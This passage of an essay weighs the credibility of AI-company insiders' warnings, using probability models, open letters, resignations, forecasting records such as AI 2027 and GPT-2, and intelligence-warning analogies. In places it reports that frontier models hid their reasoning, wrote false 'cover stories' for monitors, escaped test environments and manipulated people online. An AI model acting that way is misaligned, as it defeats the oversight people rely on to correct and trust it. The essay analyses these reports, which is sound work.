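|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |

The odder claim starts out much less probable than the vague one, but becomes more probable once each has a second witness. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this pattern as testimony that is too odd not to be true. The pattern holds only when the witnesses are independent, because two people who read the same memo will also agree on odd details.

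The model can also represent a shared outlook. Suppose three insiders looked at three different tests but learned to interpret tests in the same place, so that either all of them are reliable or none is. The probability that all three warn is then 0.56 if the danger is real and 0.06 if it is not, a ratio of 9, and the estimate rises to 50%. Their agreement still adds evidence, but considerably less than it would if they had judged separately.

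### The 2024 letter

If the 13 signatories of the 2024 open letter had each supplied separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be about 1.6 million, enough to make most readers nearly certain of the danger. The letter is much weaker evidence than that because it is a joint statement of general concerns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports the signatories' claim that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. The signatories listed risks from deeper inequality to loss of control over AI, and asked for an anonymous channel for raising concerns and a promise of no retaliation.

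Each signatory had personal knowledge of one item on this list, the confidentiality agreement with their own employer. Thirteen people are good witnesses to that, although a single copy of the contract would have been equally good evidence. Outsiders had discussed the risks for years, and no signatory described a test or a decision that had made them worse. The signatures are therefore much stronger evidence for the complaint about secrecy than for the danger.

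All the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as Tom's Guide notes, so a reader can't tell whether they worked on one team or several. But the signatories came from two rival companies, so their warning is somewhat less likely to reflect only mistakes or quarrels at one of them.

### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has many more signatories. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports 1,134 on the first day, the letter's own page lists 1,171, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports more than 1,300 by September, presumably because people kept signing.

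The signatories agreed on one request, that the US government support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI that does AI research. As Stan points out, they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than the letter's text. Samuel Marks, a signatory who leads a research team at Anthropic, also went further, later writing that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent. We don't know how many of the other signatories meant the same. People can sign the same sentence for different reasons, and careful wording attracts more signatories.

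Insiders are the best possible witnesses to what their own companies believe. Several, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That nearly proves the companies hold this belief, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is right or whether automated research would get out of control.

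The signatures themselves are weak evidence of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked nothing by signing, and some may have signed because their boss had. An employee with no strong view would then be about as likely to sign whether or not the danger was real.

Some of the 76 personal comments on the letter's page give more evidence than the signatures do. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, writes that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities he still found the recent pace of progress a shock. Dawn Song of Meta points to CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Rahtz and Song work for different companies and draw on different measurements. Rahtz also reports a change of mind, which suggests that he saw something he hadn't expected. But both comments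 are about how fast AI is improving, and outsiders can see much of that from released models.

### The endorsements of Coxon

Besides Hubinger, two safety researchers publicly backed Coxon. Marks did so in a personal capacity, and Joe Benton told his own story three days after the thread, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Lichtenberg describes both as Anthropic researchers, but Benton had left the company about two weeks before Coxon did and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, argues that support from people "still employed at the labs" turned a resignation into a disclosure. Of the three Anthropic supporters, Hubinger and Marks still worked there, but Benton did not.

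Their evidence overlaps heavily. Marks mentions AI systems from several developers that hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Benton cites the attack on Hugging Face, as Coxon had, and an Anthropic report on models that manipulated people online. The companies had already announced these incidents, so mentioning them again adds nothing to what the public could already read. Benton's own contribution is the judgement that Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

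Hubinger and Marks come closer to corroborating each other on the state of their own field. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that developers have methods to "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but none that can robustly align them. He added that the plan, as far as one exists, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to train their own successors. Both men are in a position to know, and they lead different teams, but they work at the same company and very likely read the same internal documents. Still, paddo reports that their chief executive told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

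Marks also wrote that concern rises with seniority, which fits Coxon's report that executives express fear in private. The two men did different jobs and may well have been describing different conversations. But a safety researcher mostly hears from people who want to talk about safety. An anonymous staff survey could test the claim without revealing secrets, but it would not explain why senior people worry more. They may have seen more test results, or the people who founded these companies may have been worried from the start.

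Shared background is easiest to trace in Benton's case. He has worked at the Alignment Research Center and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and considers himself part of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the most serious risks. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. The day after Coxon's thread, Christiano joined OpenAI's board. According to Axios, he wrote that without better alignment he expects humans to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Both may be right, but their warnings are not fully independent, even though they come from rival companies. The same arguments reached both of them years before either saw a model from 2026.

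The numbers were also circulating early. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question mentioned loss of control. Catastrophe by one route can't be more likely than catastrophe by any route, so the answers show how loosely people handle such figures. Hubinger could also have reached his "over 10%" without inside information. On the invented numbers, the three endorsements belong closer to the 25% for a single source than to the 50% for separate tests and a shared outlook.

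### The November report

The most specific claims come from the sources outsiders know least about. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates". They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. They also said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

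Agreement on an odd detail like the cover story should count for more than agreement that AI is dangerous, by the reasoning behind the table above. A journalist can also question people separately and compare their accounts before any are published. Some of the sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People following a script would probably have agreed on what to demand.

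The phrase "familiar with" is the weak point, because someone can be familiar with a debate without having seen the test it is about. Some of the sources were outside the two companies, but Mills does not say how many, or how many sources had watched a model misbehave. If two researchers saw the cover stories and 25 colleagues read their write-up, the report rests on two observations. Mills could have settled much of this without naming anyone by stating how many sources had seen the logs themselves.

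In the replies she prints, neither company denied the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays to pretraining for a recent model. These replies fit the report but don't confirm the cover stories.

The four cases should not be treated as independent evidence, because the people behind them overlap. Marks signed the July letter, and so did Jan Leike, who had warned about OpenAI in 2024. In September, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Axios had been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months. Some of those people may be the sources of the November report, and some have probably signed the letter. The same researcher could appear in three of the four cases, once by name, once as a signatory and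 once as an anonymous source.

### Colleagues who said nothing

How much three warnings add depends on how many people saw the evidence. In the running example, a sincere insider stays silent with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, so each silence halves the odds of danger and each warning triples them. Suppose ten insiders made separate observations, and three warned while seven said nothing. Together, their responses multiply the odds by 27/128, or about 0.2, so the audience should lower its estimate from 10% to about 2%.

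That calculation assumes that everyone is free to speak. As with a single insider, fear of a penalty makes each silence less informative.

| Share of would-be warners who dare to speak | Ratio for each silence | Estimate after 3 warnings and 7 silences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 2% |
| Half | 0.78 | 34% |
| One in ten | 0.96 | 69% |

With the same ten people and the same three warnings, the estimate can be anywhere from 2% to 69%, depending on how frightened the other seven are. An audience that knows only the number of warnings can't calculate it.

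Outsiders don't know how many silent witnesses there are either. Most of the thousands who did not sign the July letter had never seen a relevant test, so their silence proves nothing. Outsiders would need to know how many people saw a given result and how many of them were alarmed. Coxon wrote, as a criticism, that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But a sceptic can fairly take this as evidence that many people with similar access to the models are less worried than he is.

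Dissenters have reasons to keep quiet too. An Anthropic employee who thinks the fear is overblown would have to publicly contradict the chief executive, the alignment lead and several colleagues, with nothing to gain. So the lack of public disagreement from Jacob's colleagues is weak evidence that they all agree with him. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* shows that open disagreement came from the Pentagon, which doesn't build the models. A survey of everyone with access would be better evidence than any number of volunteered opinions, if it published how many people were worried, how many weren't and how many didn't answer.

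### Who is copying whom

When one insider speaks out and others follow, the others may already have held the same view, or they may have adopted it from the first speaker. Outsiders can't easily tell which.

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who hide their opinions for fear of the consequences, and his work helps to explain what commentators now call a preference cascade. In a group of ten frightened employees, one might speak regardless, another once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. After the first post, all ten speak within hours. If the boldest had taken a job elsewhere, nobody would have spoken. The ten hold the same beliefs in both cases, and the credibility of those beliefs depends on the evidence behind them. Even when one warning prompts the next, the employees may still have made their observations independently.

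In an information cascade, people copy earlier speakers even when their own evidence points the other way. Suppose ten colleagues give their opinions in turn. Each starts with an open mind and has a private test result that is right two times in three. The first two have alarming results and say so. The third has a reassuring one, but two results against one favour danger, so the third agrees with them. Everyone after that is in the same position and also agrees. Only the first two opinions depended on what the speaker had seen, so all ten together have a likelihood ratio of 4, whereas ten separate alarming results would have had a combined ratio of 1,024.

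Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more it is repeated. Some people repeat the claim because they have come to believe it, and others do so to protect their reputation. A reader who sees Coxon's warning on X, on CNN and in three newspapers may feel that there are five separate warnings.

According to paddo, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they already held. For the insiders this is largely right. None of them got the belief from Coxon. Hubinger can't have formed a view of human extinction in the 83 minutes before he posted, Marks had signed the July letter six weeks earlier, and Benton had already left. But they hadn't hidden the belief very well. Amodei had given Axios his 25% estimate in 2025, so the cascade may have made insiders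 speak more bluntly more than it revealed what they believed. Researchers who have read one another for a decade could also have gone through an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, long before September. Each would now sincerely report as a personal conviction something that few of them had checked.

Copying explains more among the public. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024, by paddo's count. The blogger attributes the difference to senior people inside the company agreeing in the replies this time. That may be part of it, but a chief executive and several chief scientists signed the July letter, and Lichtenberg finds that it had nothing like the same effect. Publicity probably helped. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow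 AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, which paddo takes as a sign of a press embargo. Lichtenberg adds that small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start an information cascade.

None of these explanations makes Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma, and the 790,000 people who liked his post had no more access to Anthropic's models than anyone else.

A public statement can still be useful for something other than evidence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Companies that want to slow down, but only together, need this kind of knowledge.

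### Information escrows

A public thread mixes up observation and imitation because each speaker can read the last. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a way round this in *Information Escrows* (2012). Their main example is sexual harassment. A victim may be willing to complain if others have complained about the same person, but not to go first. If every victim waits for another, the offender is safe. An information escrow holds each report in confidence and releases it only when a set condition is met. For an AI company it might work like this:

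1. An insider writes down what they saw, and the service encrypts and dates the account.
2. The insider sets a condition for its release, such as a second report about the same model.
3. The service compares each new report with those it already holds.
4. If nothing matches, the account stays sealed, and the employer never learns that it exists.
5. If something does match, a lawyer contacts each insider, and they decide together what to do.

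Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs such a system for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor enters details that identify the attacker. When another survivor names the same person, a lawyer contacts each survivor and explains the options. Psst.org, another nonprofit, adapted the idea for technology workers, who can put a concern in an encrypted "safe". Psst.org's legal team looks for others who have reported something similar.

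The number of reports that triggers a release matters a great deal. Suppose five insiders at a company make separate observations, and each files a report with the usual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The audience knows how many reports trigger a release, but learns only that the escrow has released something.

| Reports needed | Chance of release if the danger is real | Chance of release if it is not | Estimate after a release |
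|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 67% | 14% |
| 2 | 91% | 26% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 6% | 57% |
| 4 | 34% | 1% | 85% |

If the escrow releases reports at a threshold of one, it is no better than a public thread, since at least one of five people will often raise a false alarm. A threshold of three makes a release worth taking seriously, but the reports on about a third of real dangers then stay sealed. The right threshold also depends on how many people could report. If a hundred employees had access, two false alarms would be almost certain, so two matching reports would be almost no evidence of danger.

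A match between two filed reports shows that two people wrote down similar accounts without going public first. The filing dates also help, because an account from August can't have been copied from a thread posted in September. But two insiders who sat in the same meeting can file matching reports based on a single observation, so someone still has to ask each of them how they know. Friends can agree beforehand to file the same story. A company could also file a false report to trigger a match and learn who else had complained, which is a good reason to have a lawyer check each report before putting anyone in touch.

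Matching reports is also harder for AI than for assault. Callisto can match on a name, but two engineers worried about the same model may describe it differently, and one may call deceptive what the other calls a bug in the test. Forecasts match too easily. "This could kill everyone by 2030" would match hundreds of other reports and show only that the fear is common. An escrow works best with reports of particular events, such as a test on a given date or an instruction to leave a result out of a report.

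## Do past records make a new warning more believable?

An escrow compares the accounts of several insiders. An audience can also judge one speaker's new warning by whether that speaker's earlier statements proved true. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies knew Coxon's name before September 2026, so the public had no earlier statements of his to check. Kokotajlo, Amodei and Hinton, however, have all made predictions for dates that have now passed.

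### How honest reports build trust

In the basic cheap talk model, the speaker sends one message and the game ends. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the same two people dealing with each other repeatedly. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Each time, the speaker reports something, the listener acts on it, and both then see whether it was true. Friends tell the truth, while an enemy can gain from a lie only once, because the listener never believes them again.

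Enemies therefore choose when to lie. Suppose a successful lie is worth 1 today, and the enemy sees an even chance that one will be worth 5 later. Waiting is worth 2.5 on average, so the enemy tells the truth today to build a reputation, then uses it to lie if the bigger occasion comes.

A clean record still makes a warning somewhat more believable, because some insincere insiders would have lied earlier. Suppose there are 100 sincere and 100 insincere insiders, and on each of three occasions a quarter of the remaining insincere ones lie. About 42 of them still have clean records afterwards, so someone with a clean record is sincere with probability 100/142, or 70%. If insincere insiders warn half the time whatever the truth, as before, a warning from this person should raise the audience's estimate of the danger from 10% to 18%, compared with 15% for a speaker with no record. If every insincere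 insider waited until after those three occasions to lie, all 200 would have clean records and the estimate would again be 15%.

A speaker's record on small matters protects listeners least when the claim is largest, as with a warning of human extinction. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If competitors even slightly suspect that the chain enjoys price wars, it will fight early competitors to deter later ones. As the last towns approach, a tough reputation is worth less and the chain gives in. Speakers who expect no further dealings with their audience likewise have little reason to protect their reputation.

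Past records do very little to make a single resignation more believable. The public had never acted on a report from Coxon and found it accurate. He also has little to lose by being wrong, because his inside access has ended and he will have no later reports for people to ignore. Nobody can check his main forecast until the end of the decade, after governments have decided whether to act on it, and nobody would survive the worst outcome to credit him with being right.

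Coxon has a professional reputation to protect, and his colleagues know things about his judgement that the public doesn't. Anonymous sources can rely on the reporter's reputation instead. Readers of Mills's November report don't know who spoke to her, but she has a reason to choose her sources carefully because she will want people to believe her next story.

Caring about reputation can also lead someone to withhold a true warning. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris describes an honest adviser whom listeners might mistake for a biased one. If the truth is what a biased adviser would say, the honest one may hide it to be believed next time. A safety researcher with an alarming test result has the same motive to keep quiet if colleagues are quick to call people "doomers".

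### What false alarms do to the next warning

In the running example, a sincere insider raises a false alarm with probability 0.2. Suppose this is the average for two equally common types, careful insiders with a probability of 0.1 and jumpy ones with a probability of 0.3. An insider whose last warning proved false is three times as likely to be jumpy as careful, so the chance of another false alarm is 0.25. The likelihood ratio of the next warning falls from 3 to 2.4, and the audience's estimate after hearing it falls from 25% to 21%. A warning from an insider whom everyone knows to be jumpy would still raise the estimate from 10% to 18%, so on these numbers, people who stop listening altogether after one false alarm are overreacting.

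Tornado warnings show how real audiences behave, since forecasters issue thousands of them and the outcome is clear within the hour. Over one five-year period, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

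Simmons and Sutter inferred from the deaths that people ignored sirens, but did not observe anyone doing so. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the south-eastern states about what they do when a warning comes, and found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents did not know that share, and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were also more likely to take shelter.

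The casualty study probably deserves more weight than the survey, because people may not take shelter as they say they do, and deaths are harder to misreport. But residents who do not know their county's ratio can hardly be responding to it consciously. They may be responding to a few warnings they remember.

People also die when forecasters miss storms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, so they give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

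Warnings about AI differ from tornado warnings in two ways. A tornado warning expires, but a forecast for 2030 stays open for years, and an impatient public may count it as a false alarm long before that date. Tornado warnings for one place also come from the same weather office, so its past errors are a fair guide to its next warning. AI warnings come from many people who disagree with each other, so one person's errors tell us little about the others' reliability. Sceptics still tend to lump them together, and their most common example is GPT-2.

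### GPT-2 and the danger that came late

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version and promised to review the decision.

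The press reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers objected that the company was withholding ordinary research and courting publicity. OpenAI's wording had been more cautious, calling the decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitting that it might be wrong. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November 2019, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two graduate students had built and released a model of about the same size.

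Nothing like the feared flood of fake text followed. The best-known demonstration of the risk came from Max Weiss, a Harvard student who used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss, who was doing research, then withdrew them. His experiment showed that misuse was possible, but malicious users seem to have found little use for GPT-2. The delay in releasing the full model does not explain this, because anyone could get it after nine months.

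People did later misuse better models in the way OpenAI had described. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which had used its tools to write posts and comments. It judged that the tools had not helped any of them gain a meaningful audience. OpenAI had therefore identified the right kind of misuse five years early, but the model it warned about was too weak to do much harm.

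This record bears directly on some of the people giving warnings today. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so a critic who raises it against him is citing his own record. But GPT-2 is weak evidence of bad judgement, because OpenAI said misuse was possible, looked for it and reported finding little, as a careful insider would. It is better evidence that insiders can misjudge when a danger will arrive, even with access to the model.

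### Kokotajlo's dated forecasts

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its concrete claims about 2022 to 2024, rating 19 as fully right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous and 7 as wrong. The share fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when a forecaster looks further ahead.

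The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. A stricter grader might have given lower scores. But some of the correct predictions were far from obvious in 2021, including that revenue from AI models would cover the cost of training them within about a year. Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo on another scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after it.

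*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews the later chapters of Kokotajlo's forecast in an interview with him. He correctly predicted that developers would stop merely making models bigger and would have them work for longer, in teams that check one another's output. He also correctly predicted that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026. He was wrong about AI learning to act by playing games, and chip factories took longer to build than he expected. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

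He published the essay about a year before OpenAI hired him, and he used public information to reason about what engineers would try next. His record is therefore evidence that he is a good forecaster, but it doesn't show that access to a company's secrets improves a forecast.

His second scenario came after he had left. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median estimates, with even chances on either side, were somewhat later. Some of its claims have come due:

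| What *AI 2027* forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best model fixes 85% of the bugs in a standard software test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
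| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The forecasters graded their own predictions. In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because they had changed which predictions they counted. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which a survey showed had not increased, and that their chapter on China had not come true.

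By November they thought they had been too cautious. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%.

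Kokotajlo's dates moved a lot during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, in the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published. Honest forecasters revise their dates when evidence arrives, but anyone scoring them must choose one dated version, or the forecaster can claim credit for whichever proves right.

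Some of the praise comes from a rival group rather than from his friends. Forecasters at FutureSearch (2026) studied the team's models before *AI 2027* came out and found the scenario far-fetched. They predicted slower progress, citing research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

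### Who was right about speed

Other forecasters, like Kokotajlo, found that events moved faster than they expected. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

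Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

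Todd has a stake in the result, because critics had accused him of falling for company hype in March 2025, and the scores vindicate him. Other scorers have rated the optimists as less accurate, or everyone else as more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the typical forecast for 2025 was close to the result on most tests. On FrontierMath, for example, respondents expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The big exception was a test of hacking ability, on which forecasters expected 62% and models scored 82%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct. Those it counts as wrong include Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Hinton's 2016 advice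 to stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years.

The ledger and Todd's scores conflict less than they seem, because the ledger marks a prediction as wrong if it comes true a year late. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the ledger rightly scores as a miss. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. His prediction was about a year too early, and it came true only for his own company. An investor who needed the date would call that a failure, but a government preparing for the change would have done better to believe him than to believe the sceptics.

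Chief executives had a motive to exaggerate the speed of progress, but judging by the scores, they seem to have exaggerated it less than most people assumed. They also had an advantage over other forecasters, because they decide how much to spend on making their predictions come true.

### Being right about speed and being right about danger

Suppose an audience thinks there is a 50% chance of very fast AI progress and a 20% chance that fast progress ends in disaster, which puts the danger at 10%. Someone with an excellent record of predicting the speed of progress then gives a warning, and the audience raises the chance of fast progress to 90%. Its estimate of the danger rises to 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The record gives no reason to change the 20%, which depends on whether people can keep control of such systems. A sceptic who replaced the 20% with 1% would still put the danger below 1%, however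 good the forecaster's record.

Kokotajlo's record on harm is weaker than his record on technology. The main danger in his 2021 essay was propaganda. He expected persuasive AI to flood the internet, and political groups to have retreated to their own versions of it by 2026. He told Collier that he had "basically missed" on this, though he thinks the effect could be larger than anyone can see, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* also found his technical claims more accurate than his claims about society. Much as OpenAI had with GPT-2, he wrongly assumed that people would misuse a capability soon after it existed.

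He did better on a prediction about safety research. He wrote that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. Collier says this happened often in 2025. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, forecasting that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of the previous two years. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters listed this as only a possible counterexample because users had partly provoked it.

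*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade away, matters to his argument about security because a country that can download a nearly equal model has less need to steal one.

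When Collier asked how much his record should persuade her to believe *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers less time but more technological change than his earlier scenario. The dates for its most frightening chapters, in which AI systems escape human control, have not yet arrived, and correct forecasts of revenue and test scores are only indirect evidence for them.

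### Three secret cases from other fields

Governments issue unverifiable warnings more often than AI companies' employees do, and later events have shown whether some of those warnings were right. American officials warned of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction in 2003, and American and British officials warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told Congress that the United States had recovered craft of non-human origin.

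#### Iraqi weapons, 2003

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had chemical weapons, mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and a programme to enrich uranium. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, but withheld the names of his sources for the most serious claims. The public version of the underlying intelligence assessment also left out much of the disagreement recorded in the secret version. Energy Department experts, for example, thought the aluminium tubes that others took for uranium equipment were for ordinary rockets.

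Critics did not have the secret file, but they had some evidence of their own. UN inspectors had been visiting Iraqi sites since November and had found no stockpiles. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. France and Germany wanted the inspections to continue. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

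The invasion let American investigators search Iraq, which settled the question. In autumn 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the search, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraqi weapons. It found that the claim about mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let the Americans question directly. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had invented the story.

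Powell appears to have believed what he said, and he had spent days removing claims he thought weak. His reputation persuaded many people who distrusted the rest of the administration, but it did not stop him from repeating false claims from a source he had never met.

#### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Late in 2021 American officials said Russia was planning to invade Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022 the British government named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. The officials withheld the intercepts and human sources that told them about Russian intentions. Commercial satellite photographs showed the troops on the border, but they might have been there to invade or to bluff.

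On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price said Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, Price replied that his statement was the declassified information. Lee objected that this was only Price's word, and reminded him of the claims about Iraqi weapons and the official assurances that Kabul would not fall. American officials were believed less because of the errors of 2003, as the tornado studies would suggest, although many of the people and methods had changed.

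Allies had doubts too. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm to be worth trying. Germany's head of foreign intelligence was in Kyiv on 24 February, the day Russian forces crossed the border, and had to leave by road.

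American officials were right about the invasion, but they also expected Kyiv to fall within days, and it never did. The fake video did not appear, perhaps because Price had exposed it or perhaps because the report was wrong. These officials were easier to hold to account than AI insiders are, because they predicted a public event within weeks. If no invasion had come, everyone would have known by spring that they were wrong, so they had a strong reason to check their evidence before speaking.

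#### Grusch's recovered craft, 2023

David Grusch had worked on the Pentagon's task force for unidentified objects. In July 2023 he told a House subcommittee, under oath, that the United States had run a secret programme for decades to recover and copy crashed craft, and that it had found "non-human" biological remains. He had not seen any of this himself but based his claims on interviews with more than 40 people over four years. He offered to give their names and the locations in a closed session.

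His supporters relied heavily on a 2022 assessment by the inspector general of the US intelligence agencies, who found his complaint "credible and urgent". The complaint was that officials had hidden information from Congress and retaliated against him. An inspector general applies that standard when deciding whether a complaint should go to Congress, and the finding does not mean that anybody had examined a craft.

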